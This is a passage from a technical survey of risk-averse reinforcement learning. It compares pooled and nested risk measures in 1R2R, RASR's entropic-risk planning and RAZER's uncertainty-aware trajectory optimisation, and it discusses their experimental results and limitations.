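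Neither response is wrong, because the measures quantify different things. If the agent's belief is accurate, pooled risk is the CVaR of the actual outcomes of its actions. Composite risk is closer to a confidence bound. Qian and colleagues derived their nested CVaR from a model that bounds the CVaR of the true environment at a chosen confidence level, replacing the outer quantile with a CVaR to make the problem easier to solve. A designer who must certify a limit on risk might want that bound, even though it can be more pessimistic than the agent's belief.

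### Currency exchange and HIV treatment

Rigter and colleagues tested 1R2R on two simulated tasks with a lot of randomness. In the first, the agent must exchange 100 units of one currency for another before a deadline, while the exchange rate fluctuates. Waiting may bring a better rate but risks a forced sale at a bad one. In the second, the agent sets the doses of two HIV drugs over 50 periods of 20 days, and the drugs' effectiveness varies at random.

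They trained each method five times and scored it by static CVaR at 0.1, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the average return of an expert policy. Two ablations show what each part of 1R2R contributes. One leaves out the reweighting, and the other uses a single model instead of an ensemble. RAMBO, an earlier robust algorithm by the same group, trains its model to make pessimistic predictions.

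| Method | Currency, CVaR | Currency, mean | HIV, CVaR | HIV, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R with CVaR | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| with one model | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| ORAAC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |

In the currency task, risk aversion doubled the score in the worst tenth of episodes and lowered the mean by about a fifth, as one would expect from caution about randomness. Those worst episodes brought in about 86 units of the second currency with risk aversion and 42 without. The ensemble made little difference, because the gap between scores of 64.0 and 61.3 could arise by chance in five runs. CODAC did slightly better than 1R2R.

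In the HIV task, removing risk aversion lowered the mean as well as the CVaR because some runs became unstable and ended with very poor policies. Without risk aversion, scores had a standard deviation of 21.9 across runs, compared with 0.5 for the full algorithm. RAMBO, which does not aim to reduce the risk from randomness, almost matched 1R2R, so the main benefit of 1R2R here was probably protection against model errors. Together, the two tasks suggest that one mechanism can address both randomness and model errors, but neither task clearly shows that it needs to address both at once.

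### Simulated robots

The other experiments use D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets for simulated robots. HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D have to run or hop forward, and Hopper and Walker2D can fall over. Each robot has a Random dataset from an untrained policy, a Medium dataset from a policy about 40% as good as an expert, a Medium-Replay dataset of everything recorded while training that policy, and a Medium-Expert dataset that mixes medium and expert behaviour.

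These environments have no randomness, so they test whether risk aversion keeps the policy near the data. On the Random datasets for Hopper and Walker2D, training diverged in at least one run without risk aversion and in at least one run with a single model. Without risk aversion, it also diverged on Walker2D's Medium-Expert dataset. On Hopper's Medium-Replay dataset, the full algorithm scored 92.9, versus 55.3 without risk aversion and 85.0 with a single model. Rigter and colleagues conclude that 1R2R is competitive with the best methods that ignore risk.

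They then added random pushes, like gusts of wind, to Hopper and Walker2D at two strengths. The table shows the CVaR scores averaged over both robots and both strengths. CQL and TD3+BC are widely used offline methods that don't account for randomness. CQL lowers the values of actions outside the dataset, and TD3+BC keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

| Method | Medium | Medium-Replay | Medium-Expert |
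|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R with CVaR | 31.2 | 42.9 | 36.6 |
| CODAC | 32.4 | 34.4 | 36.5 |
| ORAAC | 13.2 | 7.0 | 10.7 |
| RAMBO | 25.5 | 36.2 | 25.6 |
| CQL | 36.8 | 31.5 | 58.9 |
| TD3+BC | 35.5 | 29.6 | 58.5 |

1R2R did best on the Medium-Replay data, which cover the widest range of behaviour. On the Medium data, CQL and TD3+BC have higher averages, although Rigter and colleagues report that 1R2R performed best there too. Its lower average comes mostly from Walker2D with strong pushes, where it scored 19.4 and TD3+BC scored 48.2. 1R2R scored higher than CODAC on nine of the twelve datasets, but lost by enough on the others that the two methods' averages for Medium and Medium-Expert are almost the same. The paper's claim that 1R2R considerably outperforms CODAC is therefore too strong.

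On the Medium-Expert data, CQL and TD3+BC were far ahead of 1R2R. Neither is averse to randomness, yet both had much better outcomes in their worst episodes than 1R2R, which was designed to improve those outcomes. A strong policy that rarely falls can therefore be safer than a cautious but weaker one. As a possible explanation for the gap, Rigter and colleagues cite earlier findings that model-based methods do less well on datasets that mix several kinds of behaviour.

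The noisy robot tests include a version without risk aversion but none with a single model, so they do not show how much the ensemble contributes when the environment is random. Further tests on Walker2D raise doubts about the ensemble's role. An ensemble of 15 members, chosen from 20, performed about the same as or worse than one of five, even though it should estimate disagreement better. With strong pushes and Medium data, the score fell from 19.4 with five members to 4.1 with 15.

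Removing the real experience from the training batches lowered the score even more, from 46.0 to 1.8 with strong pushes and Medium-Replay data. 1R2R does not reweight the real half of each batch, so this half follows the dataset's own transitions. The result weakens the claim that risk aversion alone is enough to avoid distributional shift, since the algorithm also depends on having real data in its training batches.

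To get these scores, Rigter and colleagues tried six combinations of α and trajectory length on each dataset and kept the one that performed best in the actual environment. They tuned the competing methods in the same way, so the comparison between methods is reasonably fair. But an engineer in a truly offline setting could not choose a policy by testing six of them in the environment. Choosing the best of several noisy results also makes the reported scores somewhat too high. The choice of α matters because the training setting does not correspond simply to the goal. They trained with dynamic CVaR at 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 to do well on static CVaR at 0.1.

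### Arguments for and against pooling

The strongest argument for pooling is its simplicity. An engineer sets one level of caution instead of two, and can add the reweighting to an existing actor-critic algorithm without learning a distribution of returns. Rigter and colleagues suggest that ORAAC and CODAC may have done badly on HIV treatment because such a distribution is hard to learn accurately from a fixed, highly random dataset. Pooling also suits offline learning, because a crash is equally bad whether chance or ignorance caused it, and the agent cannot collect more data to reduce its ignorance.

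However, the single setting α cannot correct one uncertainty without changing the other. Young showed that how much an ensemble disagrees can depend as much on the scale of its starting weights as on the data. If members disagree too little, the engineer can only compensate by lowering α, which also makes the agent more cautious about randomness. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest composite risk, as in SENTINEL, when one of the estimates is poorly calibrated. Their experiments did not compare pooled risk with composite or averaged risk, so the evidence does not show which works best offline.

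Pooling also discards information that would be useful after training, because a pooled score does not distinguish unfamiliar actions from those that are just unpredictable. EQN, by contrast, can hand control to a fallback policy when its ensemble members disagree, and engineers can then collect data for that situation.

### Offline methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent offline methods tend to separate the two uncertainties or to improve the belief over models. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), a method for physical robots, also trains an ensemble whose members predict a mean and a variance. It estimates randomness from the predicted variance and missing data from the variance across members. Its imagined trajectories follow the ensemble's average prediction, and the policy uses the variance across members to identify which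 predictions not to rely on. In 1R2R, by contrast, disagreement between members affects the policy only through the spread of the candidate states.

*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) changes the belief over models. It trains 100 Gaussian models on the dataset, gives them equal starting probabilities and then reweights them, whereas 1R2R uses five models with fixed, equal weights. A smaller group sampled from the 100 models generates the synthetic experience. A larger and better-weighted ensemble could make pooled risk more accurate, although 1R2R's poor results with 15 models suggest that size alone is not enough.

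*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* criticises earlier offline methods for conflating epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, which 1R2R does on purpose. It also objects to the common practice of taking the lowest value in an ensemble, because this can misrepresent uncertainty where data are scarce. It introduces both an algorithm and a way to generate offline datasets with adjustable risk profiles. These datasets could help separate an algorithm's response to randomness from its response to gaps in the data, which is difficult with D4RL's fixed datasets.

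## RASR: risk measures that allow exact planning

Pooled and composite CVaR generally give the same ensemble different scores, so an engineer must choose between them. If entropic risk replaces CVaR, the two scores are always equal. In *RASR*, Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022) use this fact to plan against randomness and missing data together, and prove how close the resulting policy comes to the best one. Their algorithms apply to problems with small, finite sets of states and actions, and use an explicit belief over models instead of an ensemble of neural networks.

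The name RASR combines "risk-averse" and "soft-robust". A soft-robust planner gives each model a probability and applies a risk measure across the models, whereas a robust planner prepares for the worst plausible model. Earlier soft-robust methods ignored the randomness within each model because they used only its mean return. RASR applies a risk measure within each model as well.

### Entropic risk and EVaR

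The entropic risk of a return Z is

ERM(Z; κ) = −(1/κ) log E[exp(−κZ)]

where log is the natural logarithm and κ > 0 sets the degree of caution. Near κ = 0 it is the mean, and as κ grows it approaches the worst possible return. For a normal distribution it equals the mean minus κ/2 times the variance.

Entropic risk is not coherent because it fails the scaling axiom. At κ = 1, a coin flip between 0 and 2 scores 0.566. Doubling the payoffs to 0 and 4 should double the score to 1.132, but it only rises to 0.675. A value of κ that suits rewards in dollars is therefore far too cautious for the same rewards in cents.

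Entropic value at risk (EVaR) removes this dependence on units by choosing κ to fit the distribution:

EVaR(Z; α) = max over κ > 0 of [ERM(Z; κ) + (log α)/κ]

Like CVaR, EVaR is coherent, equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α shrinks. (Hau and colleagues define the risk level as 1 − α, so their level 0.99 is α = 0.01 here.) EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same level. For a normal distribution at α = 0.1, EVaR is 2.15 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 1.755 for CVaR.

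### Why nested and pooled entropic risk agree

Let θ stand for the model, or for the ensemble member. The entropic risk within one model satisfies

exp(−κ ERM(Z | θ; κ)) = E[exp(−κZ) | θ]

Applying entropic risk across models, with the same κ, averages E[exp(−κZ) | θ] over θ. This average is E[exp(−κZ)], so the result is −(1/κ) log E[exp(−κZ)], the entropic risk of the pooled returns.

For example, suppose two equally likely members predict returns of {0, 2} and {6, 10}, with κ = 1. The average of exp(−Z) is 0.5677 for the first member and 0.0013 for the second, so their scores are 0.566 and 6.675. Applying entropic risk to these two scores means averaging 0.5677 and 0.0013, which gives 0.2845, and −log 0.2845 is 1.257. Pooling the four returns gives the same average, (1 + 0.1353 + 0.0025 + 0.00005)/4 = 0.2845, and therefore the same score of 1.257.

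With different parameters for the two layers, the identity fails:

| κ within members | κ across members | Nested score | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.257 | 1.257 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.913 | 0.684 at κ = 2, 1.257 at κ = 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.028 | 0.684 at κ = 2, 1.257 at κ = 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.684 | 0.684 |

An engineer might still want different parameters. If returns are normal with standard deviation σ_A within every member, and the members' means are normal with standard deviation σ_E, the nested penalty is

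½ (κ_A σ_A² + κ_E σ_E²)

With σ_A = 3, σ_E = 4 and both parameters at 0.1, the penalty is 1.25. Raising κ_E alone to 0.2 increases it to 2.05. A higher κ_E can add caution about missing data or correct for an ensemble whose members disagree too little, but with unequal parameters the planner can no longer work with the pooled returns alone.

EVaR does not satisfy the identity at any level below 1. In the same example at α = 0.1, pooled EVaR is 10.7 below the mean and nested EVaR is 15.0 below it. Hau and colleagues define their framework as one risk measure nested inside another, but their EVaR version optimises pooled EVaR, which is a different objective.

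### A fixed model or a new one at every step

The identity holds for any belief over models. To plan with it, Hau and colleagues also assume that the environment's transition probabilities are drawn independently from the belief at every step. The pooled returns then have exactly the same distribution as returns from a single model whose transition probabilities are the average over the models. Optimizing RASR's entropic objective or pooled EVaR therefore reduces to ordinary risk-averse planning in this average model. Hau and colleagues conclude that the planner does not need to treat aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately.

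However, averaging the models discards information about how much they disagree. Suppose that under one belief, every model gives a 10% chance of a crash on each drive. Under another, there is a 90% probability that crashes never happen and a 10% probability that they happen on every drive. Both beliefs have the same average model, which predicts at least one crash in ten drives with probability 65%. If the true model is the same on every drive, 65% is correct for the first belief, but the correct probability for the second is 10%.

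Redrawing can also make a plan look too safe. Suppose a route has two stretches, and each returns +1 if it is clear and −1 if it is blocked. Stretches are always clear in one model and always blocked in the other, and the two models are equally likely.

| True model | Equally likely totals | Entropic risk at κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed for both steps | −2, +2 | −1.325 |
| Redrawn at each step | −2, 0, 0, +2 | −0.868 |

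If the agent could take a different route with a guaranteed return of −1, a planner that assumes the model is redrawn would reject that route, even though it is the better choice when the model is fixed.

If the model is fixed, the agent can also learn from the first stretch. Suppose it can stop after that stretch and receive 0 for the second. It should continue only if the first stretch was clear, because the second will then be clear too. With this policy, the totals are +2 or −1, and the score improves to −0.355. If the model is redrawn for each stretch, the agent learns nothing about the second stretch from the first. The second stretch scores −0.434 on its own, which is worse than 0, so the agent should always stop.

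*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) shows that even an agent that maximises the mean return needs to distinguish between an unknown probability that stays fixed and one that is redrawn at every step. In the paper's example, an agent receives 1 at every step until the process ends, and the discount factor is ½. The probability of continuing is unknown, with a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. If it stays fixed, the mean return is 2 log 2, or about 1.386. If it is redrawn at every step, the mean return is about 1.333, the same as in the average model, where the probability of continuing is ½.

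Hau and colleagues also cite proofs that finding the best policy for fixed models is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The problem is NP-hard even with two models and the plain mean, which is the special case κ = 0 of RASR's objective. RASR's efficiency therefore depends on the redrawing assumption, which they say they chose because it is easier to optimise. They leave fixed models to future work.

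Robust planners are less affected. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes a 2005 result by Iyengar for worst-case planning, where an adversary picks the transition probabilities separately for each state and action. The result is that the adversary gains nothing by changing its choices from step to step if the agent's policy does not change over time.

Among ensemble methods, 1R2R matches RASR's assumption because it draws each imagined step from the whole mixture. In EQN and SENTINEL, each ensemble member keeps its own training targets, which is closer to assuming a fixed model.

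### Planning when the risk level changes with time

Bellman's equation for the mean works because the mean of a return can be calculated one step at a time. Entropic risk has the same property, by the identity above with the next state in place of θ. Hau and colleagues cite a theorem by Kupper and Schachermayer that entropic risk is the only convex risk measure with this property among those that depend only on the distribution of returns. The mean (κ = 0) and the worst case (κ = ∞) count as special cases of entropic risk.

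Discounting causes a complication. Because entropic risk depends on scale, multiplying a return by γ is equivalent to changing the risk parameter:

ERM(γZ; κ) = γ ERM(Z; γκ)

At step t, rewards count for γᵗ times as much as at the start, so the planner has to use κγᵗ instead of κ. If vₜ(s) is the best score from state s at step t, then

vₜ(s) = maxₐ ERM(r(s, a) + γ vₜ₊₁(S′); κγᵗ)

where r(s, a) is the reward and S′ is the next state in the average model. The planner starts with the last step and works backwards.

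The best policy can therefore change over time even if the situation does not. Suppose κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and in some state the agent can take a guaranteed 4 or a coin flip between 0 and 10. At the start, the flip scores 3.80, so the agent takes the 4. Two steps later, κγᵗ is 0.081 and the flip scores 4.01, so the agent takes the flip. The agent becomes less cautious over time, whether or not it has learned anything. Such a discounted objective can be a poor fit for safety, because a crash late in an episode may be just as harmful as an early one.

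The policy does not need to depend on past rewards, because adding a constant to every possible return adds the same constant to every score. It does not need to depend on past transitions either, because the model is redrawn at each step, so they give no information about later ones. Randomising between actions does not help, because the entropic score of a mixture is never higher than that of its best action. An optimal policy can therefore be deterministic and depend only on the state and the time step.

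For tasks without a fixed end, κγᵗ shrinks towards zero, so the objective approaches the ordinary mean. The algorithm plans cautiously for the first T steps and follows the policy with the best mean return after that. If Δ is the gap between the largest and smallest reward, the resulting loss in entropic risk is at most

κ Δ² γ²ᵀ / (8(1 − γ)²)

With Δ = 1, γ = 0.9 and κ = 1, planning 34 steps ahead keeps the loss below 0.01. This result also requires the average model to stay the same over time. The paper states this condition as a single transition function for all steps, which would literally mean a fixed model, but the proof relies only on the average model being constant.

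For EVaR, the algorithm solves the entropic problem for many values of κ, adds (log α)/κ to each score, and keeps the policy with the highest total. This works because EVaR is a maximum over κ, and a planner can maximise over policies and κ in either order. The score can have several peaks as κ varies, so the algorithm has to search a grid of κ values. At α = 0.01, with Δ = 1 and γ = 0.9, 76 values are enough to guarantee an error of at most 0.1.

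### Results on three planning problems

Hau and colleagues tested the EVaR version on three standard problems. Model uncertainty is small in river-swim but strongly affects the return. It is large in population but has little effect, and inventory combines features of both. The table shows EVaR at α = 0.01, estimated from 100,000 simulated runs of 1,000 steps. The second column lists the risk measures each method applies across and within models.

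| Method | Across / within models | River-swim | Population | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RASR | EVaR, pooled | 50 | −7,020 | 294 |
| Naive | entropic, constant κ | 50 | −8,291 | 290 |
| Erik | entropic / mean | 45 | −8,628 | 290 |
| Derman | mean / mean | 7 | −7,259 | 287 |
| RSVF | value at risk / mean | 45 | −8,874 | 257 |
| BCR | value at risk / mean | 34 | −8,731 | 281 |
| SRVI | CVaR / mean | 34 | −8,714 | 280 |
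| Chow | CVaR in the average model | 23 | −7,238 | 290 |

RASR scored highest on population and inventory and tied with Naive on river-swim. Derman, which ignores risk, did very badly on river-swim. Several methods that guard only against model uncertainty were too cautious on population, where that uncertainty matters little.

The comparison with Erik, from *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019), comes closest to testing the effect of adding caution about randomness. RASR did better on all three problems. On population, however, Naive, which also guards against both uncertainties but keeps κ constant, scored only slightly better than Erik, so most of RASR's lead there is associated with its changing risk level. The comparison with Chow provides no evidence about missing data, since both methods plan in the average model.

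The test also favours RASR. It uses the score that RASR maximises and redraws the model at every step, whereas RSVF, BCR and SRVI were designed for a fixed model. The ranking could be different if the simulation kept each model fixed.

Hau and colleagues say that RASR also outperforms the other methods when measured by CVaR or value at risk. This is mostly true. In a second evaluation with 10,000 shorter runs, however, Derman had a slightly better value at risk than RASR on population at the 0.01 level (−3,976 against −4,059). Erik even had a slightly higher EVaR than RASR on inventory (296 against 295), so small differences on that problem are unreliable.

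RASR was much faster than the other methods in the paper's timing comparison. On the population problem, it took 24 seconds, compared with 861 seconds for Chow and 110,306 seconds (about 31 hours) for Erik. To save time, the experiments ran the entropic planner only once, starting from a very large κ, and used the values κγᵗ from that run as the grid for EVaR.

### Planning with a belief that changes

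If the true model is fixed, every transition is evidence about it. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) accounts for this by making the value depend on the agent's belief as well as the state. At each step, the planner takes the mean outcome within each model, applies a risk measure such as CVaR across the models, and updates the belief by Bayes' rule. *Approximate Bilevel Difference Convex Programming for Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2023) solves this problem approximately.

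Planning over every possible future belief takes a lot of computation. *Bayesian Risk-Averse Q-Learning with Streaming Observations* (2023) defines the value for the current belief only. For each state and action, the belief is a Dirichlet distribution, which the agent updates by counting the transitions it has seen. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* also writes its Bellman equation for a given belief. Planning for one belief is simpler, but the resulting plan does not account for what the agent will learn.

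All of these methods use dynamic risk and average over the randomness within each model. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the earlier work behind 1R2R, instead applies CVaR to the total return and makes the belief part of the state. Its algorithm, also in Rigter's thesis, combines Bayesian optimisation with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures.

Entropic risk also works with a changing belief. A planner can use RASR's equation with the belief as part of the state, averaging the next-state probabilities over the current belief. In the two-stretch example, this gives the correct scores for a fixed model, −1.325 without the option to stop and −0.355 with it. The number of beliefs that can arise is the obstacle, rather than the risk measure. A fixed but unknown model is a hidden part of the state, and the survey *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive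 Criteria* (2023) lists work on entropic risk with hidden states going back to 1994.

### Corrections and extensions since 2022

In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) found an error in a widely used method of planning with CVaR, which Chow and others proposed in 2015. The method tracks a changing risk level and, like 1R2R, defines CVaR through an adversary who shifts probability between outcomes. It correctly evaluates a fixed policy. When searching for the best policy, however, it lets the agent choose its actions after the adversary has moved, which can make the predicted value too high and the chosen policy suboptimal. A finer grid of risk levels does not fix this. The error affects the Chow baseline and the 2021 Bayes-adaptive method, which extended the decomposition without proof. RASR's search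 for EVaR is unaffected because it exchanges the order of two maximisations, not of a maximisation and a minimisation.

*Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) presents the time-dependent equations again, as a general method for risk-averse planning. Later work has looked for policies that do not depend on time. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) drops the discount factor, so the risk parameter stays constant and one unchanging policy is optimal for either measure. This result applies to transient problems, which are roughly those that eventually end.

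*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) keeps the discount but applies entropic risk with the same parameter at every step. This also guarantees an optimal policy that does not change over time. The approach is close to RASR's Naive baseline and optimises a different quantity from the entropic risk of the total return. Two papers from late 2026 study how much data it needs. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers learning from a simulator, and *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) covers learning from a fixed dataset.

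Benyamine and colleagues studied which risk measures across models allow Bellman equations whose values depend only on the state. They take the mean within each model, as the older soft-robust methods do, and consider monotonic measures that depend only on the distribution. Only the worst case and the best case qualify when the models are fixed, and the mean also qualifies when they are redrawn. CVaR and entropic risk do not qualify. The result is consistent with RASR, because RASR's values also depend on the time step, and it explains why a soft-robust planner usually must track something besides the state.

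*Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) makes the agent's caution depend on what it knows instead of the time step. EVaR is also the lowest mean that an adversary can reach by changing the distribution while staying within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the original. The paper's method limits the Wasserstein distance instead and makes that limit proportional to the entropy of the agent's belief, so the limit shrinks as the agent identifies the true model. In the paper's two-model example, the gap between the agent's value and that of a planner that knows the model falls from 8.4 under a uniform belief to 4.4 at 95% confidence, and to zero once the agent is certain of the model. The agent is then risk-neutral, so it has no protection against randomness.

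## RAZER and later safety filters: planning with a learned model

RASR computes a score for every state at every time step, which is practical only for small problems. A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so it needs a different kind of planner. It can learn a model of its own motion, simulate many sequences of actions in the model, and carry out the start of the best one. *Risk-Averse Zero-Order Trajectory Optimization* (Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues, 2022), presented at the 2021 Conference on Robot Learning, describes a planner of this kind called RAZER. RAZER avoids actions with noisy results (aleatoric uncertainty) but seeks out actions whose results it cannot yet predict (epistemic uncertainty), because trying them improves the model. It also separately limits the probability of breaking a safety constraint, and it includes both kinds of uncertainty in that probability.

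### Choosing actions by simulation

RAZER searches for a plan with the cross-entropy method. In its main test, it works as follows:

1. The planner draws 128 action sequences at random from a normal distribution, each 30 steps long.
2. It simulates every sequence in the learned model and adds up the costs.
3. It keeps the ten cheapest sequences, fits a new normal distribution to them, and draws again, for three rounds in total.
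4. The robot carries out the first action of the resulting plan, observes where it ends up, and starts planning again.

The search is zero-order, meaning it needs only the cost of each sequence and no gradients, so the cost can jump where a plan breaks a rule. Replanning after every action is called model predictive control.

The model is an ensemble of five networks that each predict a normal distribution for the next state, as in 1R2R. RAZER simulates a plan with a technique from PETS, a planner that Chua and colleagues published in 2018. The technique starts with several copies of the current state, called particles. At every step, each particle moves to a state sampled from the prediction of a randomly chosen network. PETS picks the plan with the lowest average cost over the particles. A danger therefore affects the choice only if at least one particle runs into it, and even then a rare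 accident may barely change the average.

### How RAZER separates the uncertainties

Noisy predictions and disagreement between members both spread the particles out, so the spread alone does not show the cause. In *Mind the Uncertainty*, a later version of the paper, Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023) therefore calculate two more quantities for each step of a plan.

The aleatoric part is the average of the variances that the members predict for the particles' next states. For the epistemic part, the planner also simulates the plan without random draws, starting each step from the previous mean prediction. Along this mean trajectory, it measures how much the members disagree about the mean of the next state and about its variance:

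epistemic part = Var(members' means) + Var(members' variances)

The second term captures disagreement between members about spread, which the epistemic check in Ensemble Quantile Networks misses. But the aleatoric and epistemic parts do not add up to the total variance. Suppose two members both predict a position of 0 metres, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 9. The total variance is 5, and so is the aleatoric part, but the epistemic part is 0 + 16. Its two terms also have different units, so measuring in centimetres would multiply the first by 10,000 and the second by 100 million. The epistemic part can therefore serve as a score for what to explore, but not as a measure of risk.

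### Three additions to the cost

RAZER adds three terms to the ordinary task cost, each summed over the steps of the plan:

total cost = task cost + w_A Σ √(aleatoric part) − w_E Σ √(epistemic part) + w_S Σ [p > δ]

The weight w_A sets how strongly the planner avoids noise, and w_E sets how strongly it seeks missing data. In the last term, p is the predicted probability of being in a forbidden region at that step, and the bracket equals 1 if p exceeds the limit δ and 0 otherwise. The weight w_S is very large, so the planner almost always chooses a plan that stays within the limit over one that exceeds it.

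The first two terms measure uncertainty about the robot's state, not about the cost. Vlastelica and colleagues want to reuse the model when the task changes, which would invalidate an uncertainty measured in costs. Unlike 1R2R, however, their method also penalizes a plan for noise in parts of the state that don't affect the task. They call the aleatoric penalty the most questionable use of state uncertainty and defend it by assuming that noisy states are hard to control.

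### Limiting the probability of a violation

Vlastelica and colleagues consider it neither necessary nor desirable to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in the safety term, which uses the full spread of the particles, much as 1R2R uses its pooled predictions. To make the calculation fast, they restrict forbidden regions to boxes and fit a normal distribution to the particles at each step, treating the dimensions as independent.

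Suppose the robot moves along a line and may not cross an edge. The aleatoric and epistemic variances add, so if each has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the total standard deviation is √(0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.71 metres.

| Distance to edge | Aleatoric spread | Epistemic spread | Total spread | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.71 m | 0.2% |
| 2 m | 0.5 m | 1.5 m | 1.58 m | 10% |
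| 4 m | 0.5 m | 1.5 m | 1.58 m | 0.6% |

A limit of 1% rejects only the plan in the middle row. The plan in the last row is just as unfamiliar, but it leaves enough room for error, so the robot may try it and collect the exploration bonus.

The normal fit can underestimate the chance of rare accidents. Suppose the edge is 2 metres to one side of the planned position. 98% of the particles are centred on the planned position and 2% on a point 3 metres to that same side, all with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The true chance of crossing the edge is about 2%, but a normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives 0.15%, so the plan is accepted under the 1% limit when it should be rejected.

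The limit also applies to each step separately. If every step of a 30-step plan has an independent 1% chance of a violation, the whole plan has a 26% chance of at least one. Finally, the penalty counts the steps that exceed the limit but not how far they exceed it. If every sampled plan breaks the limit, the planner still picks one, and it treats a 2% risk at one step the same as a 90% risk.

### Tests on four simulated tasks

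Vlastelica and colleagues designed BridgeMaze to test the two attitudes separately. A cube must cross lava by one of three bridges. The upper bridge is the longest and has walls. The lower one is shorter but has no walls. The middle bridge is the shortest, but random gusts can blow the cube off it. Without an exploration bonus, PETS found the lower bridge and kept using it, so its model learned little about the rest of the maze. RAZER covered more of the maze as w_E increased.

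In the test of the noise penalty, both planners used the same model, trained on data from an exploring agent. PETS sometimes tried the windy bridge and reached the goal in 58% of 50 runs. RAZER reached it in up to 96%, depending on w_A. When w_A was too high, the cube moved so slowly that its reward fell. Because the planners shared a model, the difference in success must come from how they used its predictions. This is good evidence for penalising noise once a model is accurate.

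In Noisy-HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot experiences random disturbances whenever its speed exceeds 6. RAZER and PETS both learned their models from scratch. PETS mostly ignored the noise, sped up and lost its balance, and ended up slower than RAZER. A second test added a virtual low ceiling. RAZER seldom broke the height limit, while PETS often did, although both had the same penalty for predicted violations. The caption for this result reports few violations "with increasing δ", which is puzzling because a higher δ allows more risk under the paper's formula.

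The other two tasks used noisy copies of the true simulator, so only the ceiling test examined the safety constraint with a learned model. In Noisy-FetchPickAndPlace, a robot arm has to move a box across a table, but noise loosens its grip over part of the way. With the aleatoric penalty, the arm slid the box through the noisy area before lifting it. It dropped the box in fewer than 20% of 100 runs, even under considerable noise. In Solo8-LeanOverObject, a four-legged robot has to lean towards two targets without touching a fragile object. RAZER almost always satisfied this constraint, whereas PETS did not, but RAZER followed the targets slightly less accurately. Because the planner knew the true dynamics in both tasks, these results show that it can manage noise, but they do not test protection against a wrong model.

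### Exploring under a safety constraint

Vlastelica and colleagues argue for rewarding an agent when it enters unfamiliar territory, because it cannot plan safely without good data. An agent that never explores may overestimate the danger of some areas and avoid them unnecessarily, or underestimate the danger of others and enter them. Exploring may also lead to the accident its designers want to prevent, so the constraint is meant to rule out unfamiliar plans near a known hazard. It does this in the table above, where the same level of disagreement blocks a plan 2 metres from the edge but not one 4 metres away.

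The BridgeMaze exploration test measured how much of the maze the agent covered, not how often it fell into the lava, so it does not show that this arrangement is safe. Vlastelica and colleagues suggest combining the bonus with the constraint when a robot moves from a simulator to the real world, but they leave testing this to future work.

The constraint also depends on the model whose errors it should guard against. As in SENTINEL, a mistake that all ensemble members share causes no disagreement, so the predicted spread is too small. Because the search compares hundreds of plans at every step, it tends to favour plans whose danger the model underestimates, as in offline learning.

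Even when the members disagree, the particles can understate the effect because they switch between members at every step. Suppose the members' estimates of a constant sideways drift have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per step. If each particle stayed with one member, the spread after 25 steps would be 2.5 metres. With random switching, the errors partly cancel and the spread is only 0.5 metres. Under a normal distribution, the chance of crossing an edge 2 metres away is then 0.003% instead of 21%. The same difference arises in RASR between a fixed and a redrawn model, and 21% is the right figure when the drift is fixed but unknown.

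Later methods explore without a bonus. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw a finite set of possible dynamics and require a plan to satisfy the constraints under all of them. The agent explores by constraining its epistemic uncertainty instead of maximising it. They prove that, under regularity conditions, the agent stays safe throughout learning with high probability, and they tested the method in simulation and on a real robot. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) instead assumes that the agent starts with a safe, cautious policy, which could come from old data or a simulator. Both approaches need some knowledge of the environment before the agent takes its first action. RAZER needs less prior knowledge but has no comparable guarantee. At best, it limits the predicted probability of a violation at each step, and the accuracy of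 that prediction depends on the ensemble.

### Adapting a barrier function to the situation

A safety filter is a separate layer that checks the action a controller wants to take and changes it as little as possible to keep the machine safe. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions*, which the discussion of SENTINEL introduced as a nested risk method, applies an ensemble to this layer. A control barrier function h is positive when the machine is safe, for example the distance to a wall. The filter then requires

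rate of change of h ≥ −k h

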